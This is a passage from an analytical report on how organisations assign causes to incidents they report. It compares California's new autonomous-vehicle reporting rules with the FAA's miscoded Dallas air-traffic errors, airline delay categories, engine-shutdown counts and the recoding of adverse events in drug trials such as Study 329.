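| Rain becomes heavier than the car is designed for | Depends on the danger | Reportable | Unclear, since rain may "degrade" the system |
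| The car hands over at the edge of its permitted area, as planned | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |

A company must also decide whether the driver took over "in response to" the failure. Suppose a mapping fault makes a car drift towards the kerb, and the driver grabs the wheel because of the drift, without knowing about the fault. The sensible reading is that this counts as a response to the failure, but counting it depends on engineers later tracing the drift to the map.

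In some ways the new rule is stricter. California DMV requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave out a failure because a replay predicted no contact, as Google did with some takeovers. The department can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data and camera footage from before a reported failure. It can also suspend or revoke a deployment permit if a company submits misleading data, according to California DMV. This should discourage deliberate miscoding, although it would be hard to prove that a company misled anyone when the definition can be read two ways.

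California now also has a shared list of causes, which researchers had lacked. The DMV template has nine codes: software issue, hardware issue, actions of other road users, weather, road or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies, and collisions. Companies enter all that apply, so they don't have to pick one code for an event with several causes.

But the codes are coarse. The 2025 draft separated software problems into mapping, perception, motion planning, prediction and other faults, while the template has a single code for all of them. To learn whether cars more often fail to detect cyclists or fail to predict where they will go, researchers will still have to rely on companies' written descriptions. The 2026 rule also doesn't require companies to report the software version, which would have helped show whether an update had fixed a problem.

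### Braking, stranded cars and police notices

Some of the new measures, such as hard braking, can be detected by a car's instruments and need little or no judgement about causes. A company testing a car must report when the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Slowing from 40 to about 33 miles per hour in half a second would qualify. The company can't exclude the event by arguing that the braking was justified.

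According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Federal regulators also investigated inappropriate hard braking by cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. These are good reasons to measure hard braking.

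However, a car that drives well can still have a high count, since braking hard for a child who runs into the road is what it should do. Companies therefore have to report the type of object that the car perceived, its distance and how fast the car was closing on it. This helps, but if the car mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the company may correctly report that it perceived a pedestrian.

The measure also misses cars that should have braked and didn't. In the left-turn example the driver braked, so the event would probably not appear in this report or in the one on system failures. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, though the 2025 draft had no minimum. This leaves out slower city streets, where cars are more likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists.

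An immobilization is "a stop on a public road in an active travel lane" by a driverless car that can't continue and that someone has to retrieve or drive away, either at the scene or remotely. Companies report how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. Most of this is fairly easy to verify. The department had previously learned of such incidents only through social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly.

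But the definition of "immobilized" could exclude many serious disruptions. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were kept on hold for 53 minutes on one call. The California State Assembly notes that the cars eventually completed their trips and returned to their depot. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then drove off by itself would not count as immobilized.

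A police officer who sees a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice, so notices come from outside the company, and nobody has to decide whether the software malfunctioned. The left turn might qualify if an officer saw it. Notices don't cover what the police don't see, though, and their number will depend partly on how many officers are around and how willing they are to write them.

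The department also still relies on the company to pass on some notices. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company has to send it to the department. The California State Assembly points out that it isn't clear how police could make sure the company does. In other cases, under the adopted rules for deployed cars, the officer sends a copy to the department directly. The rules set no specific penalty for receiving a notice.

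The department has reason not to rely entirely on companies' accounts. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost its driverless permits after claims that it had shown officials video of the crash but paused it before the dragging.

### Help from a distance

A driverless car can also get help from staff who don't drive it. California distinguishes a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or advice when it "encounters a situation it cannot manage". An assistant might tell a car that it can pass a parked lorry, or give it a new goal, but the car continues to drive itself.

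Correcting a car in this way is an override, but it didn't count as a disengagement under the old rules because nobody switched off autonomous mode. Under the new rules, it doesn't count as an immobilization if the car then moves on. If the car does become immobilized, the company must list what it tried first, including remote assistance. The new reports therefore mostly cover remote assistance that failed.

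This matters because remote assistance may be frequent. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had been intervening every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's chief executive at the time, Kyle Vogt, said its cars were receiving remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. These figures are compatible. A car that averages 10 miles per hour and needs help every 4 miles will need it every 24 minutes. If each session lasts 45 seconds, the car receives help about 3% of the time, which makes it sound much more independent than saying it needs help every 4 miles.

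Neither figure shows how many of these sessions mattered for safety. A car may request confirmation of a correct plan, or it may be about to drive into a closed road. To tell these cases apart, companies would have to record what the car was going to do and what the assistant changed.

California still doesn't require companies to publish how often their cars get remote assistance. A company seeking to run driverless cars must describe in its safety case what triggers this assistance and give the average and maximum connection delays. It must also train its remote assistants and tell the department who they are. But none of the regular reports has a field for the number of sessions. The 2025 draft would have recorded some remote interventions, including ones the car had not requested. But it seemed to cover only those tied to particular occurrences, such as blocking an emergency vehicle,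 so it might not have produced a full count.

### Driving under a deployment permit

The old reports also omitted driving under deployment permits, which came to account for much of the autonomous driving in California. Companies with testing permits drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, including 32.3 million with passengers, according to the California State Assembly. The two periods differ, but disengagement reports clearly covered a shrinking share of the autonomous driving that the public encountered.

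The new rules extend reporting to deployed cars, which is a substantial improvement. However, the report on system failures applies only when a person takes over, so it can't cover a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. If such a car malfunctions and stops in a traffic lane until someone collects it, the company reports an immobilization. If the same malfunction makes the car pull over to the kerb, which is safer, neither report clearly applies.

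Companies that supply privately owned cars can also leave out the date, location and vehicle identification number when they report failures and immobilizations, according to the California DMV. This protects owners' privacy but makes it very difficult for an outsider to match a reported failure to a video, a police record or a witness's complaint.

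## What happened when aviation let the reporter assign the cause?

In California, each test company decides why a driver took over, and outsiders rarely have the recordings needed to check its answer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to give its air traffic control facilities similar freedom. When two aircraft came too close together, managers at the facility guiding them decided whether the controller or the pilot had caused it. But in these cases there were radar and radio recordings, and federal investigators used them to reclassify the events at one facility.

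That facility was the Dallas-Fort Worth TRACON, a radar room that guides aircraft approaching and leaving the area's airports. Controllers there generally had to keep aircraft at least 3 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. It was an operational error if a controller let aircraft get closer than 90% of the minimum, and an operational deviation if an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination. Managers could attribute an event to the controller, to the pilot (a "pilot deviation") or to both. They could also call it a "non-event", meaning the aircraft had kept the required distance. "Pilot deviation" and "non-event" were benign codes for the facility because neither counted against its controllers.

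### Taking the controller's word

In 2004 Anne Whiteman, an FAA employee in Dallas, complained that managers at the radar approach control facility (TRACON) were covering up errors. *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, largely confirmed this. For about seven years, supervisors had settled suspected errors by asking the controllers involved whether they had kept the aircraft far enough apart. If the controllers said yes, the supervisors closed the case without replaying the recordings. A written order from 2000 barred staff from using recorded data "until an error is declared".

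The facility reported 2 errors between January 1 and June 24, 2004. Its manager, who had just learned of the investigators' findings, then ordered staff to replay the recordings of every suspected error. The facility reported 36 errors over the rest of the year. Investigators also replayed 15 suspected errors that supervisors had dismissed in May and June, and found that 5 were real.

The FAA promised to fix the problem, partly through two years of unannounced inspections. Managers started investigating suspected errors, but they often assigned them the wrong code.

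### Sixty-two miscoded events

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), a second report with the same title, identified 62 events that managers had miscoded between November 2005 and July 2007. Managers had coded 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events, but 52 were operational errors and 10 were operational deviations. Fifteen of the errors belonged in the FAA's two most serious categories.

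One method was to choose a convenient radar sensor. The facility had three, and their measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers often ignored the sensor that fed the controller's own screen and used another that showed enough separation. For example, if the controller's screen showed two aircraft 800 feet apart vertically and another sensor showed 1,050 feet, using the second reading would turn an error into a non-event. A manager could perhaps defend either choice in a single case, but not a habit of picking whichever sensor cleared the controller.

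Managers also closed some cases as non-events because controllers and pilots had supposedly coordinated before the aircraft came too close, but the recordings showed that they had coordinated afterwards.

In other cases, managers blamed the pilot for something the controller had caused or contributed to. In September 2006, an operations manager recorded a pilot deviation because the pilot had been slow to turn. FAA experts working with the investigators found that the controller had given the instruction too late for the pilot to keep 1,000 feet from the other aircraft.

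In February 2006, a controller assigned one aircraft an altitude of 2,500 feet and cleared another to climb to 2,000 feet, although the rules required 1,000 feet between them. They came within 100 feet vertically and about a mile horizontally. Managers filed this as a pilot deviation too. A pilot may well have strayed, since the planned gap was 500 feet, but even then managers should have recorded the controller's error as well.

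Blaming the pilot also removed the event from the FAA's severity figures. The agency graded controllers' errors by how close the aircraft came to each other and set targets for reducing the worst ones, but it did not grade pilot deviations in the air. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) estimated that a third of 478 pilot deviations would have fallen into the two most serious categories, but the FAA declined to start grading them.

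### Who signed off

The operations manager on duty reviewed the recordings and proposed a code. If he proposed a controller error or a pilot deviation, he had to reach consensus with the quality assurance manager and either the facility's manager or her assistant. If he proposed a non-event, only the quality assurance manager had to agree, so dismissing an event required fewer people than classifying it as an error or a deviation.

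The quality assurance manager was supposed to be the check on this process, but he reported to the facility's manager and her assistant, who wanted a low error count and wrote his performance evaluation. The Inspector General called this an inherent conflict of interest and held seven managers responsible for the miscoding, including two quality assurance managers.

People outside the facility had several chances to stop it. Regional safety staff told managers that some events coded as pilot deviations were obviously controller errors, and the managers ignored them. A separate group of FAA inspectors was supposed to confirm that pilots had caused the deviations. But if the pilot's airline belonged to a programme that let pilots report mistakes without punishment, the inspectors assumed that the code was right and forwarded the case to the programme. If the programme's reviewers cleared the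 pilot, nobody asked the TRACON to reconsider whether the controller was responsible.

The FAA's safety office made its last unannounced visit in June 2005, a few months into the promised two years. It then reviewed some radar data remotely and asked the facility to assess itself. The facility reported "100% compliance". In March 2007, auditors from the same office called the facility's process for reviewing incidents "commendable", according to the Inspector General. Five months later, the FAA named the facility the region's large TRACON of the year, an award based partly on its error count, even though investigators were already looking into the new allegations.

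### Strong evidence of intent, but no motive

The investigators compared Dallas with other TRACONs from March to mid-July 2007. In Dallas, 8 of the 32 events classified as pilot deviations (25%) should have been classified as controller errors, versus 14 of 533 (just under 3%) elsewhere.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair. Investigators examined the Dallas recordings much more thoroughly, listening to only a sample from other facilities, and they knew which facility was under suspicion. But the other TRACONs would have needed about 133 miscoded events to match Dallas, and it is hard to believe that investigators missed nearly 120 of them.

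The Inspector General found "compelling evidence" that the miscoding was deliberate. The managers were experienced, the errors were obvious, and colleagues had pointed some of them out. Two managers also told investigators that they saw it as their job to avoid blaming the controller, although they said they meant within the rules. The Inspector General concluded that if the miscoding was not deliberate, the managers were negligent or incompetent.

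Investigators could not establish why the managers did it. Pay was an unlikely motive because raises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 targets. Only one target concerned controller errors, and Dallas was one of more than 125 TRACONs. Investigators also found no sign that senior officials had asked for lower numbers. Managers may have wanted to protect their controllers or their own reputations. In the 2005 investigation, a supervisor recalled the previous manager saying that his performance ratings depended on the number of errors, but this was hearsay about a different manager.

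Later summaries stated the motive with more certainty. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008) said that managers had miscoded events "in order to record fewer operational errors". That is a plausible reading of the evidence, but the investigators had not drawn that conclusion.

The miscoding does not seem to have led to a crash, since no one had ever attributed an accident to a Dallas-Fort Worth controller. But at least three pilots received letters of warning or correction after managers miscoded controllers' errors as pilot deviations.

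The Inspector General recommended replacing the facility's management, having an FAA office outside the air traffic organization conduct unannounced audits, and installing automatic detection faster. The Inspector General also recommended clearing the records of wrongly accused pilots and reconsidering the award, which the FAA rescinded. The most important recommendation was probably that quality assurance staff nationwide stop reporting to the managers of the facilities they checked.

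In January 2012 the FAA moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices. The move made the investigations more independent, but the offices had 16 investigators to do work that at least 300 people had previously done, often part-time. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), managers at 15 of 25 facilities doubted that the offices had enough staff or local knowledge.

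### Was Dallas typical?

After the Dallas allegations, two congressmen asked whether other facilities were doing the same thing. The 2009 audit is a good model for checking this. Auditors randomly chose 13 facilities other than Dallas and drew a statistical sample of 166 of the 484 pilot deviations nationwide in which aircraft had come too close. At the 10 facilities they visited, they also examined 206 other events that the facilities had decided were not controller errors. They checked radar and voice recordings as well as the paperwork.

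The audit looked for controller errors among events with benign codes, because a facility would hide them there. An audit of only declared errors would have missed the Dallas problem.

The auditors found 3 miscoded events among the 372. One had been coded as a pilot deviation but should have been coded as a controller error, and the other two were minor losses of separation that facilities had dismissed. The Inspector General projected from the random sample that facilities outside Dallas had miscoded between 1 and 7 controller errors as pilot deviations in fiscal year 2007, and concluded that the Dallas problems were "not systemic".

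This seems right, but the projection is more precise than one miscoded event in 166 can support. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2008 report, which found 14 miscoded pilot deviations at other TRACONs in less than five months of the same fiscal year. The later audit excluded airspace violations in which aircraft stayed far enough apart, and perhaps some of the 14 were of that kind. Neither report explains the difference.

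The auditors also could not tell whether the controller had contributed to four of the pilot deviations, because the radar data was gone. High-altitude control centres kept such data for 15 days and TRACONs for 45, while the inspectors investigating pilots had 90 days to finish. Even if all four were controller errors, only 5 of 166 (3%) would have been miscoded, still far below the 25% in Dallas.

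The evidence on non-events is weaker. The auditors chose those 206 events by judgement, so they could not generalise the result to the whole country. The events also came from fiscal year 2008, after the new Dallas investigation had begun, when managers elsewhere had good reason to be careful. Only 63 of the 206 came from TRACONs. The high-altitude centres had software that flagged aircraft flying too close together, so auditors could examine alerts that managers had dismissed. TRACONs had no such software, so auditors there could examine only incidents that someone had chosen to log.

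### More errors, or better detection?

FAA figures had long suggested that facilities without automatic detection were missing errors. In fiscal year 2003, the 20 high-altitude centres handled about a quarter of air traffic operations and reported 684 errors, according to the Inspector General. The other 504 facilities handled about three times as much traffic and reported 501. At the centres' rate, they would have reported about 2,050. Low-altitude work is different, so the true number could have been higher or lower than that, but it seems very unlikely that these facilities made only 501 errors.

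The FAA then began installing automatic detection at TRACONs and towers, and it let controllers report their own mistakes without punishment. Reported errors rose by 53% between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA said the increase was mostly due to better reporting.

To test whether better detection fully explained the increase, the Inspector General looked at the high-altitude centres, which had detected errors automatically for years. If it did, their error count should have stayed roughly level, but it rose by 39%.

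Another part of the increase came from a change of code. Controllers in Southern California had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal. In 2010 an FAA safety office revoked the waiver as unsafe and recoded 147 landings as errors. Those landings account for 23% of the national increase. Removing them makes the two groups look much more alike:

| Facilities | Errors, 2009 | Errors, 2010 | Increase |
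|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres, with long-standing automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities | 881 | 1,398 | 59% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 recoded landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |

Better detection explains little of the rise elsewhere if the centres are a good guide, but they are an imperfect one because a person still had to classify each alert as a controller error, a pilot deviation or a non-event. Managers may have become stricter after Dallas. The FAA had also begun to emphasise catching pilots who repeated instructions incorrectly more than before, which probably raised the count at every kind of facility.

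Serious errors are presumably harder to overlook, so their rate is a somewhat better indication of whether safety changed. Errors in the two most serious categories rose from 2.44 to 3.32 per million operations, so safety probably got somewhat worse that year, though by less than 53%.

The following year's total was almost unchanged, at 1,895, but only because of another recoding. In August 2011, part of a disabled airliner stuck into the protected area around a runway in Charlotte, and controllers cleared 157 take-offs and landings past it. The FAA first coded these as runway incursions, then changed them to non-events because senior officials judged that safety had not suffered. Both 157 and zero seem odd counts for one disabled plane. With the 157 included, the national count would have risen by 9%.

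In fiscal year 2012 the published figure jumped to 4,394. HeraldNet (2013) attributed the rise to the FAA switching on more automatic monitors, and concluded that many more close calls had occurred than the agency knew about. Officials said comparisons with earlier years were misleading and they would need a new baseline, according to WTVR (2013). This explanation is stronger for 2012 than it was for 2010, because detection had changed so much at facilities that used to rely on self-reporting.

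The two totals may also count different things. The 1,895 were operational errors, which by definition are the controller's fault. WTVR described the 4,394 as losses of separation, which normally include ones caused by pilots. If the new total did include pilot-caused losses, some of the increase came from no longer sorting events by cause.

Detecting more events can also make a safety measure look better. From 2011 the FAA tracked how many of every 1,000 losses of separation were high-risk, with a target of no more than 20. The 2011 rate was 24.5. For 2012, WTVR reported 41 high-risk events among the 4,394, which works out at 9.3 per 1,000. A system that detects thousands of extra minor events will lower this rate even if the number of dangerous ones stays the same.

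Automatic detection still left a lot to human judgement. The regional offices investigated only alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. About half of the voluntary reports described events missing from the FAA's main database, so managers did not know about them. Software that measures distance also can't determine why two aircraft came too close. In the old database, half of all reports listed the cause as "inappropriate use of displayed data", which could mean that the controller was tired, badly trained or inexperienced.

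### Airlines and their own delays

US airlines assign causes to their own late flights. Each month, 13 of them tell the Department of Transportation why flights arrived at least 15 minutes late or were canceled. They divide the minutes of delay among five categories: air carrier (causes within the airline's control), extreme weather, the national aviation system (including air traffic control and airports), security, and late-arriving aircraft.

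The codebook, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Technical Reporting Directive #40* (2025), gives examples for most categories but says the lists are incomplete. Some of its rules separate a delay from its original cause. Suppose a fault makes a plane leave 40 minutes late, it arrives 60 minutes late, and its next flight is 50 minutes late as a result. The airline reports 40 minutes under its own category and the other 20 under the national aviation system, which covers any extra delay after departure. It reports the next flight's 50 minutes under late-arriving aircraft. Only 40 of the 110 minutes of delay caused by the fault therefore count as the airline's.

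In 2024 Congress changed the codebook. It passed a law saying that ten kinds of event "shall not be included within the Air Carrier code". The Department of Transportation's *Cause of Airline Delay and Cancellation Categories under Section 511(b)* (2026), published on September 3, puts them in a new category of their own, with effect 45 days later. They are:

- cleaning an aircraft after a passenger's death
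- damage from extreme weather, debris or sabotage
- baggage or cargo delays from the failure of a bag system that the airline does not control
- cyberattacks, if the airline had followed the security rules
- unexpected failures or shutdowns of government systems
- brakes that overheat in a safety incident requiring emergency procedures
- unscheduled maintenance that can't wait
- medical emergencies that are not the airline's fault
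- removing an unruly passenger
- airport closures because of volcanic ash or wind

Most of these are reasonable. An airline can't do much about sabotage or a volcano. The exception is unscheduled maintenance, which may also be the most common. Although an airline can't choose when a part fails, it can make failures less frequent by inspecting parts more carefully or replacing them sooner. If an airline reports 1,000 "Air Carrier" delays a month and 300 of them are for urgent repairs, its figure will fall by 30% under the new rule even if no flight leaves earlier.

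The Department of Transportation argues that the data will be more accurate because it will match what Congress decided is outside an airline's control. But a decision by Congress about who should be responsible for a broken part can't settle whether better maintenance would have prevented the fault.

The department expects the rule to reduce harm to airlines' reputations, a benefit it values at more than the cost of changing computer systems, which it estimates at no more than $112,567 for all 13 airlines. Passengers will probably lose out, because airlines promise meals and other help, and in some cases compensation, for long delays within their control. The department calls this "a transfer of value from consumers back to air carriers". It can't estimate the amount because it doesn't know how often the ten events happen. It did not ask for public comments because, it said, the law left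 it no discretion.

Congress made this change openly and for every airline at once, unlike the miscoding in Dallas. The separate category also lets readers add the excluded delays back to the "Air Carrier" figure, which they could not have done if the department had filed them under weather. The sum won't exactly match the old figure, because airlines already coded some of these events, such as lightning damage, elsewhere. Since all ten share one code, nobody outside the airline will be able to tell whether a broken part or an unruly passenger caused a delay.

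### Counting engine shutdowns whatever the cause

Aviation also has a safety rate that doesn't depend on anyone's account of the cause. Before a two-engine airliner can fly long routes over water, far from any airport, regulators want evidence that its engines rarely stop. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, approval based on service experience depends on the world fleet's 12-month average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns. A manufacturer therefore has a lot to gain from a low rate.

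The definition in US federal regulations (eCFR) covers an engine that stops in the air and is shut down, "whether self induced, flightcrew initiated or caused by an external influence". Suppose a crew shuts down an engine because a warning light indicates that it is losing oil, and mechanics later find that the engine was fine and the sensor was faulty. The shutdown still counts, and the manufacturer can't remove it by attributing it to crew caution, as a self-driving company could with a driver's takeover.

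Manufacturers still investigate causes, but separately from the count. A federal regulation, republished on the website CustomsMobile, requires them to report the shutdown rate "for all causes" and also to investigate any shutdown caused by their product's design. If they diagnose the cause wrongly, engineers may fix the wrong thing, but the published rate will still be correct.

Manufacturers exclude planned shutdowns for flight training from the rate. This exclusion is a benign code, but a narrow one that depends on a decision made before the event. The definition also excludes an engine that stops and immediately relights automatically, and one that keeps running without producing the desired thrust. So if a crew reduces a rough engine to idle instead of shutting it down, the event doesn't count, even if the engine was in worse condition than the one with the faulty sensor.

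Ignoring the cause works well for shutdowns because they are rare, easy to recognize and usually worth investigating. It works less well for events that are frequent and mostly harmless, like most of those in Apple's first disengagement report.

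## What has medicine learned from recoding adverse events?

Drug trials, like the engine shutdown rate, begin by counting everything. Study 329, a trial of antidepressants in teenagers, defined an adverse event as any harmful or unintended change in a patient, "whether or not considered drug related". Hundreds of complaints in doctors' own words are hard to compare, so people sort them into codes before adding them up. Independent researchers have since recoded several sets of events, in some cases without knowing which patients had taken the drug. Their results show when the choice of code matters.

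### From a complaint to a code

Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, describe who classified what in that trial. A doctor at each site, called the investigator, asked patients a neutral question, such as whether they had felt different since starting the treatment, and wrote down the answer. The investigator and the drug company then made these choices:

| Choice | Options | Who made it |
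|---|---|---|
| Description, or "verbatim term" | Free text, such as "sore throat" | Investigator |
| Dictionary term | A fixed list, on which "sore throat" became "pharyngitis" | Company |
| Severity | Mild, moderate or severe | Investigator |
| Seriousness | Serious if it led to hospital admission, involved a suicidal gesture, or the doctor described it as serious | Investigator |
| Cause | Five grades, from "unrelated" to the study drug to "related" | Investigator |

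Severity and seriousness are separate judgements. A severe headache is usually not a serious event, and trials differ on which events are. The protocol in *Strategic use of new generation antidepressants for depression* counts death, threats to life, hospital stays, lasting impairment and birth defects as serious, with no general option for other events the doctor considers serious.

The most widely used dictionary today is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. It gives each event a standard term and places it in a broad class, such as cardiovascular or psychiatric disorders. It generally stays close to the doctor's own words, so "sore throat" remains "sore throat". The company's term, "pharyngitis", means an inflamed throat, which is a respiratory problem. But in a patient on this kind of antidepressant, a sore throat can also come from an involuntary muscle contraction,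 which is a nervous system disorder. Whoever chose "pharyngitis" had made a diagnosis, perhaps without meaning to. MedDRA still leaves coders some choices, such as whether to put dizziness under cardiovascular or neurological disorders.

Deciding whether the drug caused an event is the hardest of these judgements. In Study 329, 11 of the 93 patients on the antidepressant paroxetine had a serious adverse event, against 2 of the 87 on a placebo, yet the investigators attributed only one of the 11 to the drug. Each doctor may have had a reasonable explanation for a particular patient, since depressed teenagers sometimes become suicidal without taking anything. But if paroxetine had been no riskier than the placebo, only about 2 of the 93 would have been expected to have such an event, which suggests that many of these explanations were wrong. Someone who codes the cause of a single override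 faces the same difficulty, usually without a comparison group that could reveal the mistake.

Some investigators also knew what the patient was taking when they made this judgement. One, who knew that a suicidal patient was on placebo, recorded the event as "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had not helped.

### Suicidal events under "emotional lability"

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329 in 1994. The trial randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine (sold as Paxil), imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. Martin Keller and colleagues concluded in a 2001 paper that paroxetine was safe and effective for this age group. Le Noury and colleagues later reanalysed the company's records and concluded that it was neither safe nor effective.

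The company had used its own dictionary, in which suicidal thoughts and acts mostly appeared as "emotional lability", a term that suggests mood swings. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events in MedDRA as "suicidal ideation" or "self harm/attempted suicide". They also found more of them:

| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
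|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's report to its files, first eight weeks | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis, including the period when patients came off the drug | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The rise from 7 to 11 on paroxetine reflects both recoding and the longer period covered by the last count. Le Noury and colleagues named three cases that others might code differently.

The label "emotional lability" probably hid the problem more than the undercount did. The rate on paroxetine was about five times the placebo rate in the 2001 paper, six and a half times in the company's report and five times in the reanalysis. A reader who knew what the label covered could have seen a worrying difference in 2001.

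The larger numbers make chance a less likely explanation. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a difference at least as large as 5 against 1 would arise about 21% of the time in groups of this size if paroxetine had no effect on suicidal behaviour. A difference at least as large as 11 against 2 would arise about 2% of the time. Le Noury and colleagues did not run such tests on harms because they knew of no valid way to interpret them.

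The 2001 paper also grouped psychiatric events with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system". This group contained 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or about 1.7 times as many per patient on paroxetine. Headaches and dizziness accounted for 54 of the paroxetine events and 50 of the placebo events. Without them, the counts are 61 and 15, which is 3.8 times as many per patient. The grouping would have hidden most of this difference even if every event had been coded correctly.

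Another rule left out any kind of event that affected fewer than 5% of patients. Suppose 12% of patients become agitated, and coders split them equally among "agitation", "anxiety" and "nervousness". Each term then covers 4% of patients, so none of them appears in the paper. Le Noury and colleagues call this dilution, and it can happen when coding is inconsistent even if no code is false.

Withdrawals from the trial also needed codes. The company's report attributed no withdrawals from paroxetine during the first phase to suicidality, although it listed one overdose. It attributed six to "intercurrent illness", which normally means an illness that happens to occur during a trial. After reading the files, Le Noury and colleagues attributed five withdrawals to suicidality. They also found a mistake that made the placebo look worse. Investigators had recorded six placebo patients as leaving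 for "lack of efficacy" at the end of the eight weeks, even though their depression scores counted as a response to treatment.

Two of the reanalysts had competing interests. David Healy had served as an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and another had done paid work for a law firm suing the company. The team took sensible precautions, such as coding the events before adding the drug names to their spreadsheets, and published their codes so that others could challenge them. But they didn't measure how often their coders agreed. They also had time to read only 93 of the 275 patient files, and reading those took about a thousand hours. In them they found 23 adverse events on paroxetine that were missing from the company's listing, though the 93 patients were not typical, because all of them had withdrawn or become suicidal.

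In *Study 329*, Healy (2015) reprints a letter in which nine of the original authors point out that MedDRA did not exist when they did the study, and argue that doing better with a newer dictionary is not a valid criticism of their work. This is a fair defence of using an older dictionary, but a weaker defence of telling doctors about "emotional lability" in teenagers without adding a sentence to explain what the term covered. It also doesn't explain why headaches were, according to Healy, moved from "body as a whole" in the company's report to "nervous system" in the paper.

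In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting Paxil unlawfully for adolescents and helping to publish a misleading article about Study 329, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). In 2013 GSK said it did not agree that the article was false or misleading. The journal first attached a warning to the article in September 2025, soon after a lawyer sued to have it retracted. The suit failed, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

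### Recoding 427 events without knowing the drug

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also noticed the term "emotional lability" applied to events that looked suicidal in a paediatric trial. When they examined other trials, they also found events wrongly labelled as suicidal. When one patient slapped herself in the face, for example, the company recorded it as a suicide attempt. The FDA decided it could not rely on the companies' labels to estimate the risk.

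Kelly Posner and other researchers at Columbia University developed a classification called C-CASA, according to the National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials*. C-CASA separates suicide attempts, which require at least some intent to die, from preparations, suicidal thoughts, self-injury for other reasons, accidents and cases with too little information. Its rules also let coders infer intent to die, for example from a gunshot to the head, even if the patient denies it.

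The data came from 25 trials with 4,562 young patients. The companies first searched their databases for words such as "overdose" and "hang" and identified 114 possibly suicidal events. The Columbia researchers then widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events, which brought the total to 427. The wider search could find suicidal events filed under other names, and it meant that coders couldn't assume every case was suicidal.

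Nine outside experts on suicide coded the events, with three assigned to each event. They read a short narrative of each one. The FDA had removed the names of the drug and company, the patient's diagnosis and all other medication, and the Columbia researchers had removed the original codes, including whether anyone had called the event serious. All three experts agreed on 366 of the 427 events (86%), and discussion settled the other 61. Four FDA reviewers who were not suicide specialists then recoded 15% of the events, including a disproportionate number of hard ones, and matched the experts 89% of the time.

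| Counting one event per patient | Companies' codes | Blinded experts' codes |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts | 78 | 34 |
| All possibly suicidal events | 114 | 128 |

The experts added 26 events that the companies had classified as something else and removed 12. Half of the additions were suicidal thoughts. One involved an 11-year-old boy who had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself, which was originally recorded as "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". Nine of the 12 removals were self-injury without suicidal intent.

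The companies missed some suicidal events, but they also labelled many lesser events as suicide attempts, and the number of attempts fell by more than half after recoding. When the FDA reran its analysis with the new codes, its estimate of the risk in depressed children went down and became more precise. An auditor who looked only for events with suspiciously benign codes would have found the 26 events the companies missed, but not the other errors. That method was a sensible way to check air traffic facilities for hidden errors, but it can't produce an unbiased rate.

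The companies and the experts agreed much more on whether an event was possibly suicidal than on whether it was a suicide attempt. So a broad code may be more reliable than a narrow one, though less informative.

The blinded experts still depended partly on the companies, which had written the narratives from case reports and hospital records. Many of the narratives contained little information about intent. The wider search found the boy with the knife only because he went to hospital, which made the event serious. If he had stayed at home, the vague label would probably have kept him out of the count.

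The FDA has since tried to improve the original records. In 2010 it recommended that trials in psychiatric patients routinely use a questionnaire that maps to C-CASA's categories, according to *Suicide related events and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder treatments in children and adolescents*. Asking patients at the time is surely better than having experts infer their intent from a paragraph years later.

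### Why a second opinion often changes little

Many trials build in recoding from the start through adjudication, in which people other than the first coder classify the same events again. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* explains that in stroke trials, local doctors assess each outcome and send some or all of the evidence, such as brain scans, to a central committee. Researchers normally use the committee's classification in the analysis. Adjudication is expensive, so several groups have checked whether it makes any difference.

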